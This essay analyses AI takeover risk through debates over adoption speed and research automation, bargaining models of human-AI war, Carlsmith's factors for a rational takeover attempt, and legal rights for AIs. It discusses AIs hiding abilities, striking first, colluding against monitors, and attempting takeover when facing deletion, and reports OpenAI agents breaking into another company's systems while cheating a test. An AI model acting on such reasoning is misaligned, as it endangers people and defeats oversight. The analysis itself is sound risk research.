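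That filter works best against systems that misbehave early and visibly. A deceptive system would behave well in minor roles to get a more important one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem that other AI tools can help detect. They also leave out military AI, a serious gap in an argument about takeover by force.

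### The economic version of the argument

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI and later co-founders of Mechanize, debated timelines on an Epoch podcast in 2025. Their views were near opposite ends of the range within Epoch. Erdil's median forecast was about 35 years until the economy grew by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Barnett's median for growth of 30% a year was around 20 years or slightly longer, partly because he was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would produce such growth.

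Erdil was much less sceptical than most economists about AI's economic effects. He expected AI to make the economy about 5% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be, while the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated about 0.5% over ten years. But Erdil did not see fast progress in agency, the ability to carry out plans and adjust them to unexpected events. For example, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, even though it had learned the game's walkthroughs.

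Erdil also made a rough estimate of how many more skills AI would master by 2030. Over about ten years, developers had increased the computing power used for training roughly a billionfold, and AI had mastered perhaps three broad areas (games, language and mathematical reasoning), or one for every thousandfold increase. He expected a little more than one further thousandfold increase by 2030, enough for perhaps one more area, after which growth in computing power would slow. He thought AI would still have several areas left to master. The hardest might be skills nearly everyone has, such as handling objects, because evolution has had so long to refine them.

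Barnett accepted most of these limitations but expected developers to overcome them sooner. Models had repeatedly mastered tests soon after critics proposed them, and language models had already applied their knowledge to new conversations much better than he once thought possible. He also suggested that AI might become economically valuable suddenly, if most jobs require several abilities at once and models gain the last missing one.

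Despite their different dates, both men thought most of AI's value would come from millions of systems doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and doubted that its main effect would come from brilliant artificial researchers in a data centre. Erdil argued that extra researchers soon run short of experiments to learn from. In 2014, for example, many AI researchers favoured the long short-term memory network, a design hardly anyone uses now, and he doubted that reasoning alone could have shown which design would win.

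The evidence from 2026 favours Barnett's dates over Erdil's, though neither growth forecast can be checked before the mid-2030s. Erdil considered AI companies' revenue more informative than test scores and admitted that he had underestimated it. In 2023 he thought the leading companies might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year within ten years, and by 2025 he expected them to reach that level in 2028 or 2029. In August 2026 the Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate alone had passed $40 billion, which is above the $30 billion at the bottom of that range (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*).

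He also said he would change his mind if models became much better at games they had never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, comes close to that test. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under its standard conditions. Short games are still much simpler than most jobs, but this is the kind of rapid improvement Erdil said was missing.

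### How automated research could outrun institutions

In the *AI 2027* scenario, a few systems become powerful before AI has spread through the whole economy. AI companies first use their models to help design better models, which then do more of the next round of research. Progress accelerates until the systems far exceed human ability. Governments and armed forces adopt them early because they fear falling behind a rival. dkalish notes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the United States and China create special economic zones in the scenario to free AI projects from some of the usual obstacles. In the scenario's worst branch, each country relies on a misaligned AI to defend it against the other, but the two AIs make a deal with each other instead.

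Whether research accelerates this much depends on what remains for people to do. A standard formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, shows why. If AI does a share s of the research work k times as fast, and the rest continues at its old speed, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research would be only five times as fast. If AI did 99% of the work, the limit would rise to 100 times. If AI could do everything, people would no longer slow research down. The formula also captures Erdil's objection. If experiments take up 40% of the time and AI cannot shorten them, research can become at most 2.5 times as fast, however capable the AI is.

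These numbers are invented, but they show why partial automation could look unimpressive until shortly before a large acceleration, and why that acceleration might never come. Better AI might reduce the number of experiments needed or the resources each one requires, but nobody knows by how much.

### The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of AI's diffusion, and that hospitals buying prediction software are among the most cautious. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The users who matter most for a takeover are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use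 their own latest models.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer some of this in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, by distinguishing access to a tool from heavy use of it for important work. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is a good reply about medicine, but it barely addresses the argument about AI companies, which could change the balance of power while hospitals change very little.

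The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that slow learning from the real world firmly limits how fast AI can advance. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed decades only because current AI learns inefficiently from data. One reader of the reply, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, doubted the comparison because learners seem to rely on movement skills that evolution built over a very long time, and AI might not have a quick substitute.

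The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the best possible forecaster or persuader should be only about as good as today's best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this misreads them, since they think human ability depends on tools and will rise as AI improves. Their reply works as long as people add something to what the AI can do alone. But in chess, as they acknowledge, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than follow its advice.

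The disagreement over control bears more directly on takeover. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restrictions are useful for systems near human level, but compares a superintelligent opponent to a hostile intelligence service. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, but a spy agency defending against a hostile service also has to make sure its own staff are loyal. By the same reasoning, developers would need to know that a very capable AI had acceptable goals, because they couldn't count on containing it.

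Narayanan and Kapoor had also called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. The AI Futures Project replied that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that in early 2020 many people dismissed the risk of a COVID pandemic because forecasts of one still relied on unproven assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor never recommended ignoring speculative risks and want governments to build general resilience against them. But the AI Futures Project is right that great uncertainty is no reason to act as though the risk were zero.

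Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to predict what follows the gradual transition they describe. The AI Futures Project's last objection is that even a crisis several decades away would deserve preparation now.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point because they thought the two sides were talking past each other. They do not expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent, since better software cannot remove obstacles outside the laboratory. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

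The two camps later published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think building strong AGI would require long experience in the real world. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen had median dates for its arrival of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about whether companies can build strong AGI mostly inside their own laboratories.

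### What adoption and research data show

Adoption figures from 2026 fit a gradual spread of AI fairly well. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

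But in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. A rise that large in six months is much closer to what the AI Futures Project expects than to a change lasting decades.

However, Anthropic measured this itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The company sells Claude and has a reputation for warning about rapid progress, so outsiders should want an independent check. AI could also "lead" a piece of work without speeding it up. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law implies that the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

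One small outside test had more mixed results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the view that judging what to study and which results to believe is harder to automate than coding.

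Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Oxford have proposed 14 ways to track how far companies have automated AI research and how well people oversee it, according to *Import AI 448* by Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic. Without figures from inside the companies, outsiders might notice an acceleration late. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that the public and most policymakers could miss its early stages.

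The adoption data are therefore little help in judging whether a sudden takeover is possible. They show that most firms change slowly, which *AI 2027* also predicts until strong AGI arrives. Figures on research automation are more relevant and more alarming, but nearly all of them come from the companies with the most at stake.

### Why slow change is not necessarily safe

Slow change from AI can still end badly, although people often treat "AI will change the world slowly" and "AI will not take over" as the same claim. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Even if they are right, 50 years reaches only to about 2075, and most of the surveys' forecasts of catastrophe run to 2100.

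Slow change gives people time to learn from mistakes, but they may not use it. The AI Futures Project points to climate change, government debt, antibiotic resistance and housing shortages, which all grew for decades while people put off dealing with them. In Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples, regulation worked well for self-driving cars, where a crash is easy to trace to a company. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, its more careful competitor. Regulation has worked badly for social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the products cause.

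Gradual disempowerment would probably build up over time, as the effects of social media did. Each step could be a sensible business decision, such as letting an AI system handle a firm's hiring because it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Regulators would have no single event to show them when to step in.

Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance depends on people remaining necessary. They expect more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI, because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be profitable. But if a system became more reliable than its supervisor, firms would have a financial reason to remove the supervisor. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise part of this problem, warning that if a person must approve every AI decision, the approval usually becomes a formality, or the firm loses out to a less safe competitor. They rely on regulation to preserve looser forms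 of human control, which assumes that governments will continue to answer to citizens whose work matters less.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the slower dangers, including concentrated power and the erosion of democracy, are serious but unlikely to be existential. It also argues that they matter more than a sudden takeover if AI is a normal technology.

Erdil and Barnett also expected a transition lasting decades, but they were much less confident that people would stay in charge. Barnett thought AGI could push wages below what a person needs to survive. AI can multiply the supply of workers and machines, but not of land, so each additional human worker might eventually add very little to production. People who couldn't live on wages would depend on owning property or on the goodwill of whoever controlled the wealth.

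Both men also expected AI systems to take part in culture and politics and to change them in ways nobody had chosen. To show how hard it would be to preserve today's values, Barnett imagined someone 200 or 300 years ago trying to preserve those of subsistence farmers. Such communities still exist, but they have almost no say in how the rest of the world works. Erdil thought a much richer civilisation might be worth some drift away from present values, and Barnett called himself an optimist about AI. Kulveit and colleagues would regard a similar future as a catastrophe, even if it took a century to arrive and no AI system broke a law.

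## Whether powerful AIs would trade with humans or fight them

Barnett thinks a violent takeover is unlikely mainly because a powerful AI, even one with goals that people dislike, could get more of what it wants by working within the law. His argument allows for AIs that are neither weak nor kind, as long as fighting is a worse deal for them than trading. That seems plausible while many AIs and people share power, but much less so once AIs are almost sure to win a fight.

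### Barnett's case for trade and law

Barnett set out his reasoning in July 2024, in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The argument has four main premises:

1. Many AIs will exist, with different goals and different amounts of power, and no single one will control everything.
2. AIs will have little reason to unite against humans, because they will also disagree with each other.
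3. Violence is costly and risky. Everyone who would lose from one AI's rule has a reason to resist it, including other AIs. Someone might expose the plot early, or defeat the plotters and shut them down.
4. The law offers AIs a good alternative. An AI could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and spend the money on whatever it values.

Barnett concludes that an AI probably wouldn't gain more than it lost from a violent takeover. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could get rich and buy an enormous number of them.

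He does not claim that AIs will be less intelligent than people, lack long-term goals or share human values. If wars of world conquest happen, he expects each side to include both AIs and humans, and he would call such a war a really bad war rather than an AI takeover. But it could also be an AI takeover if AI systems ended up controlling the winning side.

A few months earlier, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett had compared AIs to genetically engineered people who might eventually become smarter, more persuasive and better at deception than everyone else. He would still expect most of them to get jobs and work within existing institutions, and he sees no reason to assume that greater intelligence alone would lead them to overthrow the government.

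Barnett also thinks that if powerful agents with different values always had good reason to attack, as the usual argument for conflict implies, history would contain far more attempts at violent takeover than it does. He disagrees with almost everyone about something, for example, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. But most people have similar abilities and depend on each other's work, and police and courts punish those who use force. AI could change all of these conditions, so peace among humans is only limited evidence that humans and AIs would live in peace.

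Erich Grunewald, another commenter, cited the Neanderthals in reply. Violence harmed early modern humans too, no single human was in charge, and humans often fought each other, but the Neanderthals still died out, largely because of human activity. Barnett answered that this shows only that a less capable population sometimes dies out. He was disputing the stronger claim that it happens by default unless the more capable population shares its values. The distinction is fair, but "sometimes" may be enough to justify concern. If it meant one case in ten, the risk would be far above the 0.12% that the median sceptic gave in the 2023 experiment.

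### Why a deal usually beats a war

Political scientists have a mathematical version of the argument that fighting is wasteful, from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to conflict between humans and AIs with roughly human-level power.

Suppose two sides, AIs and humans, are dividing everything of value, which adds up to 1. If they fight, the AI side wins everything with probability p. War costs the AI side a and the human side h, whoever wins. The expected results of fighting are:

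AI side: p − a

Human side: (1 − p) − h

Now suppose they agree to give the AI side a share x and leave the rest to humans. The AI side does better than by fighting if x is more than p − a. Humans do better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − h, which means x has to be less than p + h. Both sides therefore prefer any deal in this range:

p − a < x < p + h

If p is 0.3 and each side's cost is 0.1, the range runs from 0.2 to 0.4. A deal that gives the AI side 0.3 leaves humans with 0.7. Fighting would give the AI side an expected value of only 0.2 and humans only 0.6, because the war would destroy the other 0.2.

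Goldstein's version uses a single fraction d that war destroys, instead of separate losses for each side. The AI side's share must then be between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (His paper prints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what the human side expects from fighting.) With p at 0.3 and d at 0.2, the range is 0.24 to 0.44.

In both versions, the range is as wide as the total losses from the war, so Barnett is right that greater losses leave more room for peace. Peace doesn't require either side to be generous or share the other's values. Goldstein nevertheless thinks war between AIs and humans is a serious possibility, because the two sides might disagree about who would win or be unable to trust each other's promises.

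### When each side expects to win

Suppose humans still think the AI side has a 0.3 chance of winning, but the AI side thinks its chance is 0.6. The AI side now demands at least 0.5, since it expects to get that much by fighting. Humans will offer at most 0.4. No deal satisfies both, although each side is acting sensibly given its beliefs.

With these costs, bargaining fails whenever the AI side rates its own chances more than 0.2 higher than humans rate them. Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal. If both sides were pessimistic, with the AI side putting its chances at 0.2 and humans putting them at 0.4, the range would widen to between 0.1 and 0.5.

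Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large disagreements. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. The war might be fought through computer networks, with weapons nobody has used before, and neither side would have a record of earlier wars to learn from. People also can't predict exactly how an AI will pursue its goals, and AIs may analyse the same evidence very differently.

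Humans may also be overconfident. Leaders who think of AIs only as obedient tools may assume that victory is certain and never consider bargaining. Each side has a reason to bluff about its strength, and Goldstein thinks bluffing could work unusually well because the truth is so hard to check.

His remedies include better measurements of AI abilities, more research into how AI systems reach decisions, and war games involving AI. Better measurements should help even if the results are bad news for humans. If both sides agreed that the AI side had a 60% chance of winning, they could settle on giving it a share between 0.5 and 0.7. Humans would get less than they had hoped, but more than the 0.3 they could expect from fighting.

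### Why a growing AI may be unable to promise peace

A deal can also fail when both sides agree on the odds of winning, if one side is becoming stronger. Suppose the AI side has a 30% chance of winning today, but everyone expects this to rise to 90%. Once it has, the AI side could demand at least 0.8, leaving humans with at most 0.2, whereas fighting now would give humans 0.6. Humans therefore have reason to attack now, unless the AI side can commit to a better deal.

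The AI side could try to compensate humans by letting them have everything until the balance of power shifts. If w is the share of all value that comes after the shift, the most humans could get from peace is:

(1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8w

This is more than 0.6 only if w is less than one half. If most of the value lies in the future, even handing over everything today isn't enough.

In this example, humans want to fight early, while the AI side gains by waiting. In practice, an early attack might just mean shutting down data centres. But an AI that expected this might strike first or hide its abilities. Hiding them could delay a preventive attack but would also make people more likely to misjudge the AI's chances of winning.

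Goldstein cites historical cases of the same fear. Some scholars argue that the First World War began because Germany wanted to stop Russia from becoming relatively stronger. In 1981, Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power may lead to war in several kinds of conflict.

How fast AI capability grows therefore affects the chance of war as well as the time available to prepare. If the AI side's chance of winning rose only from 0.3 to 0.4 before the next negotiation, humans could still get a share of up to 0.7 then, so they would have no reason to fight now. The same is true of the step from 0.4 to 0.5 and each later step. Gradual growth makes war less likely, but humans who looked only one step ahead would choose peace every time and could still end up with a share of no more than 0.2.

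Some promises that would reassure humans would also change the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker, for example, whereas it would become stronger if humans let it improve itself. Goldstein thinks compromises on these issues would be unusually difficult. He suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and how much AI systems can improve other AI systems. These limits would reduce the pressure to attack early, but companies and governments would have to give up some of the abilities they are racing to build.

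### Why a war might be hard to limit

If a war did begin, both sides would usually benefit from limiting it. Goldstein illustrates this with a simple game:

| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| AIs fight a total war | Each gets 0.1 | AIs get 0.3, humans 0 |
| AIs fight a limited war | AIs get 0, humans 0.3 | Each gets 0.4 |

Humans and AIs both do best if both fight only a limited war, but holding back is dangerous for either side if the other doesn't. With these payoffs, each side should fight a limited war only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will do the same.

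Human enemies often limit their fighting without an explicit agreement by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These limits work partly because each side has something similar to lose. A country that bombs its enemy's cities can expect the enemy to bomb its own. AIs, however, might have no cities or civilians, and biological weapons might not affect them. Their data centres may also be in human cities, where people could hardly attack them without killing other people.

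Goldstein's proposals for creating such boundaries include separating military AIs from civilian ones and giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. A separate territory would reduce one danger but create another, because a state run by AIs would be much better placed to organise a war.

### When the AI side is almost certain to win

Suppose the AI side has a 98% chance of winning a war, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of only 1% of everything at stake. Both sides would still prefer a peaceful deal that gave the AI side between 97% and 99% of the total, but humans would get just the remaining 1% to 3%. If the AI side were certain to win and fighting would lose it only 0.1%, humans could get at most 0.1%.

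In the model, even a dominant AI has a reason to prefer a deal to conflict, but the deal may be terrible for humans. Goldstein excludes AIs far stronger than humans from his analysis. He compares them to people stepping on anthills, who lose too little from the conflict for bargaining to matter.

An optimist could reply that a tiny share of the economy may still be a lot. If AI made the world economy 10,000 times larger, 0.1% of it would be ten times today's output. Kulveit and colleagues would call this outcome relative disempowerment. But the reply depends on AIs keeping the deal after they become strong enough to break it. Growth also doesn't create more land on Earth, and AIs could want the places where people live.

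### When takeover would be worth attempting

The bargaining model treats each side as a single decision-maker. Carlsmith lists what must be true for a takeover attempt to be rational for one AI or one group of AIs.

The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, and it must know enough about the world to notice that takeover is an option. It must also care about results far enough in the future for a takeover to help. An AI told to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world if that would take longer. Training may not produce AIs like this, but Carlsmith expects companies to aim for many of these abilities because they make AIs useful.

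Even an AI that met all these conditions would still have to prefer takeover to its best peaceful option. Carlsmith breaks this choice into five factors:

- **Satisfaction:** how much the AI values its best option that doesn't involve takeover.
- **Ambition:** how much it values the situation after a successful takeover.
- **Inhibition:** how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
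- **Chance of success:** how likely it thinks its best takeover plan is to work.
- **Aversion to failure:** how bad it thinks a failed attempt would be.

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith compares an AI's choice to that of an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Whether the theft is worth it depends on how much she likes her present life, objects to stealing, and fears getting caught, so knowing that she would like the money isn't enough to predict that she'll steal it.

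If an AI weighs its options by their expected value, the chance of success it needs is:

(L − F) / (S − F)

Here L is the value to an AI of its best peaceful option, F is the value of a failed takeover, and S is the value of a successful takeover minus its dislike of what it had to do. The numbers below are invented.

| The AI's situation | L | S | F | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
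| Has pay and legal rights | 60 | 90 | 0 | More than 67% |
| Has neither | 10 | 90 | 0 | More than 11% |
| Has neither, but strongly dislikes deception and harm | 10 | 20 | 0 | More than 50% |
| Expects its developers to delete it soon anyway | 0 | 90 | 0 | Any chance at all |

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also commented on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, pointed out that Barnett's argument fits this framework as a claim about satisfaction. Barnett thinks trade and legal rights would make an AI's peaceful option very good. The table shows why a good peaceful option matters but may not be enough, since an AI with a 90% chance of winning would attempt a takeover in all four cases. It also suggests that an AI with nothing to lose could be dangerous even if it had a poor chance of winning.

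### How much ability an easy takeover requires

Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument for expecting AI takeover depends heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI could ignore the possibility of failure and choose a route that avoided whatever it disliked doing, so even a slight preference for more power would be enough to motivate a takeover. In an example from Bostrom, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith observes that this plan is much less appealing if it carries even a 1% risk that someone will shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip.

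The AI must also want what would be left after a takeover. Someone might happily accept a peaceful, prosperous kingdom but not want to rule it after a nuclear war. So the traditional argument works smoothly only if the AI can win easily, avoid any methods it objects to, and leave most of what it values undamaged.

Sceptics can strengthen this point by listing what an AI would have to do to win. It might have to plan in secret, break into well-defended computers, overcome armed forces, hold off rival AIs, and then keep power stations and chip factories running. If it had an independent 50% chance of being good enough at each task, it would have about a 3% chance of being good enough at all five. Carlsmith suspects that many people aren't worried about takeover because they doubt that any AI will be this capable, and that they would worry much more if they assumed one would be.

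But these abilities are unlikely to be independent, because the same general improvements in reasoning and planning could help with all five tasks. At the other extreme, if every AI good enough at one task were also good enough at the rest, the chance would be 50%. Several AIs could also combine different strengths. The list is therefore a good reason to doubt that the first AI to become dangerous at hacking could take over the world, but much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do by 2100.

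Carlsmith thinks weaker AIs matter even though later ones may be stronger. If a weaker AI has only a modest chance of taking over, developers can make the attempt unattractive by improving security, training the AI against deception and offering it a better peaceful alternative. Such AIs could then help with the research and monitoring needed to keep their successors safe.

### If human labour loses its value

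Trade protects humans only if they have something to trade. Today, a country that conquered its neighbour and killed the inhabitants would have to pay for the war and would lose the inhabitants' work. If AIs did every job better and more cheaply, they might lose very little by killing or displacing people. People usually take what they want from other animals instead of trading, partly because most animals have nothing to offer that people can't simply take.

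The bargaining model can include this. Let t be what the AI side gains from peaceful trade with humans. The most humans can get in a deal is then:

1 − p + a + t

Suppose the AI side has a 95% chance of winning a war, would lose the equivalent of 5% of everything at stake by fighting, and would gain the equivalent of 30% from trade because it still needs human workers. Humans could then get up to 40% of everything at stake. If AIs no longer needed those workers, the gain from trade would fall to zero. The loss from fighting would probably fall too, because a strike or sabotage by humans would do less damage. If that loss fell to 1%, humans could get at most 6%.

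The usual economic argument that AIs would trade with humans is comparative advantage. Even if AIs are better at everything, both sides can gain when humans specialise in the work where their disadvantage is smallest. Barnett similarly argues that specialisation and large-scale production create wealth for both sides. But comparative advantage does not guarantee that human work will be worth more than the land and energy people need to survive, and Barnett himself has said that AGI could push wages below subsistence level. An AI might then gain more by using a city for raw materials than by employing the people in it.

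A better reply is that humans can live off property. Many retired people do no paid work but still own houses, shares and pensions, and younger people don't vote to confiscate them. One reason is that anyone who helps take another group's property has to worry about being next. AIs that wanted to keep their own wealth might support strong property rights for the same reason. Older AIs might be especially keen to, because newer models will eventually outperform them too.

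The comparison with retired people shows how humans could remain safe without being useful, but it has weaknesses. Retired people can vote and have families, and most younger people expect to retire one day, whereas no AI expects to become human. AIs could also protect each other's property but not humans', as colonial governments often protected settlers' property while taking land from the people who already lived there. Property rights would protect humans most reliably if taking human property also endangered the property of powerful AIs.

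This problem could arise without an AI seizing anything. Trade and law make violent conflict less attractive, but they don't determine whether humans or AIs write the laws. Cotton-Barratt worried that after a peaceful takeover, AIs might decide that humans used too many resources, legally reduce their rights and cull most of the population, leaving a small number in something like a nature reserve.

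### Whether AIs would act together

Barnett's argument is much weaker if AIs can cooperate with each other better than with humans. When Goldstein posted the introduction to his paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, one reader objected that the world was unlikely to split into a human side and an AI side. Goldstein answered that his argument only requires one AI, or several acting together, to become powerful enough to compete with human states.

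His paper describes how AIs might gain power gradually. They could begin with labor strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits them, and later pay for AI police to protect them. A very large corporation run by AIs might eventually have as much power as a state. AIs could also fight a civil war without a government of their own, perhaps starting in a country with weak institutions.

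Carlsmith says AIs might coordinate either because they share long-term goals or because they have different goals but can make a deal that benefits them all. Copies of the same model are more likely to share goals, but even they might not if each copy wanted power for itself. AIs from different companies may differ more, though similar training methods could give them similar faults. Carlsmith adds that humans might also lose control if several AIs independently stopped obeying them.

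A deal among AIs to take over would face some of the same problems as a deal between AIs and humans. The members would have to keep the plan secret, agree on their chances and trust each other to share the winnings. Suppose ten equally powerful AIs have an 80% chance of taking over together and would split everything equally. Each can expect 8% of the total, minus losses from fighting. The attempt might be worthwhile if each already owned 5% lawfully, but not if each already owned 8%, because it would gain nothing by fighting. Peaceful growth in AI wealth can therefore remove the motive for violence, but in this example only once humans' share has fallen to 20%.

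Goldstein suggests building AIs with many different designs to make it harder for them to coordinate. Using some AIs to monitor others could also help. But Carlsmith warns that people who rely on powerful AIs to control other powerful AIs could lose control if the AIs all cooperated. He thinks the world may well avoid a situation in which one AI can take over alone. He is less hopeful about avoiding one in which human control depends on AIs not choosing to seek power, or on people successfully limiting what AIs can do.

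### Legal rights for AIs

Barnett and Goldstein both think legal rights could make peace more attractive to AIs. An AI that can own property and enforce contracts has a legal way to pursue its goals, which it would lose by starting a war. Goldstein also cites research suggesting that countries are less likely to fight their trading partners, and that rising powers are less dangerous when they are satisfied with the existing order. He is more worried about AIs without rights, because they would have no legal way to improve their position and therefore a strong incentive to rebel.

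However, the same rights that make peace more valuable to an AI in the bargaining model could also help it become strong enough to win a war. A misaligned AI could obey the law while it earned money, bought computing power and gained people's trust, then break the law once nobody could punish it. Rights reduce the risk of war only if obeying the law is still better for the AI than fighting after its power has grown.

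The effect of giving AIs rights probably depends on which rights they receive. A right to payment for work gives an AI something to lose, and a government could still limit how much computing power the AI buys. A right to refuse shutdown or improve itself would directly shift the balance of power toward AIs. Voting rights are especially difficult because AIs can be copied, and if every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could win an election. Goldstein favours bringing AIs into democratic institutions because democracies have rarely fought each other, but that record comes from countries whose voters could not be copied.

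Even if AI property rights prevented a war, they could speed up a lawful transfer of power to AIs, which Barnett would not necessarily mind. He concedes that a peaceful transition could still produce an almost worthless future, for example if AIs built a vast civilisation in which nobody was conscious, but considers this unlikely. For someone who wants humans to remain in control, these rights might make a violent takeover less likely but gradual disempowerment more likely.

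## What training methods and observed behaviour show about AI goals

Whether a powerful AI would prefer trade to a takeover depends on what it wants. The best available evidence about that comes from how developers train AI systems and how those systems behave. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, find this evidence reassuring. They founded Mechanize, which gives them a business interest in AI progress, and were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will produce AIs with preferences very different from human ones, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

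Barnett and his co-founders make a good case that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident. But in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a test. This makes it harder to trust that developers will catch and correct such problems in time.

### How gradient descent differs from evolution

A neural network turns an input into an output through many simple calculations, which depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them. Developers set the parameters by gradient descent. They give the network an example, measure the error in its output, and calculate whether a slight increase in each parameter would make the error larger or smaller. They then change every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat the process with more examples. For one parameter w, with a small step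 size s, the rule is:

new w = old w − s × (rate at which the error changes as w increases)

Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w and should output 6 when the input is 2. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The squared error changes at a rate of −16 with respect to w, so a step size of 0.05 raises w by 0.8, to 1.8. The output is then 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring w close to 3, the correct value.

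Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to natural selection. Evolution favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it would have been hard to predict from this that humans would enjoy ice cream. They think it will be just as hard to predict what an AI will want once it has more power.

Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution had much less control over humans than developers have over a network. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Evolution is therefore like designing a learning program and then leaving it to learn by itself. Gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce behaviour, which makes it more like learning in a human brain. People tend to absorb the values they grow up with. For example, someone raised where everybody considers lending at interest immoral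 will very probably think so too.

Upbringing shapes values but doesn't always control behaviour. The medieval Church taught that lending at interest was a sin, and many Christians did it anyway.

A more serious objection is that developers can change every parameter without choosing what each one does. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed out that developers control training through a fairly simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, both of which would easily fit into DNA. The reader added that, in practice, developers try measures of error that seem sensible and see what works.

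An invented example shows what this can leave undecided. Suppose a model rates each possible answer with this formula:

rating = a × (how much it helps the user) + b × (how much it pleases the grader)

If helpful answers always please the grader to the same degree during training, helpfulness and the grader's approval have the same value, x, and the rating is (a + b)x. Gradient descent can bring a + b to whatever total the developers want. But a and b affect the error in the same way, so every step changes them by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. A model that rates answers only by helpfulness and one that rates them only by the grader's approval could behave identically throughout training, but they would behave differently once a false answer pleased the grader more than a true one.

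Good behaviour in training may therefore reveal little about a system's goals. Developers could fix this fault by adding examples in which helpfulness and approval differ, but only if they had thought of the difference. Real networks have no parameter labelled "helpfulness", so such differences are much harder to find in them.

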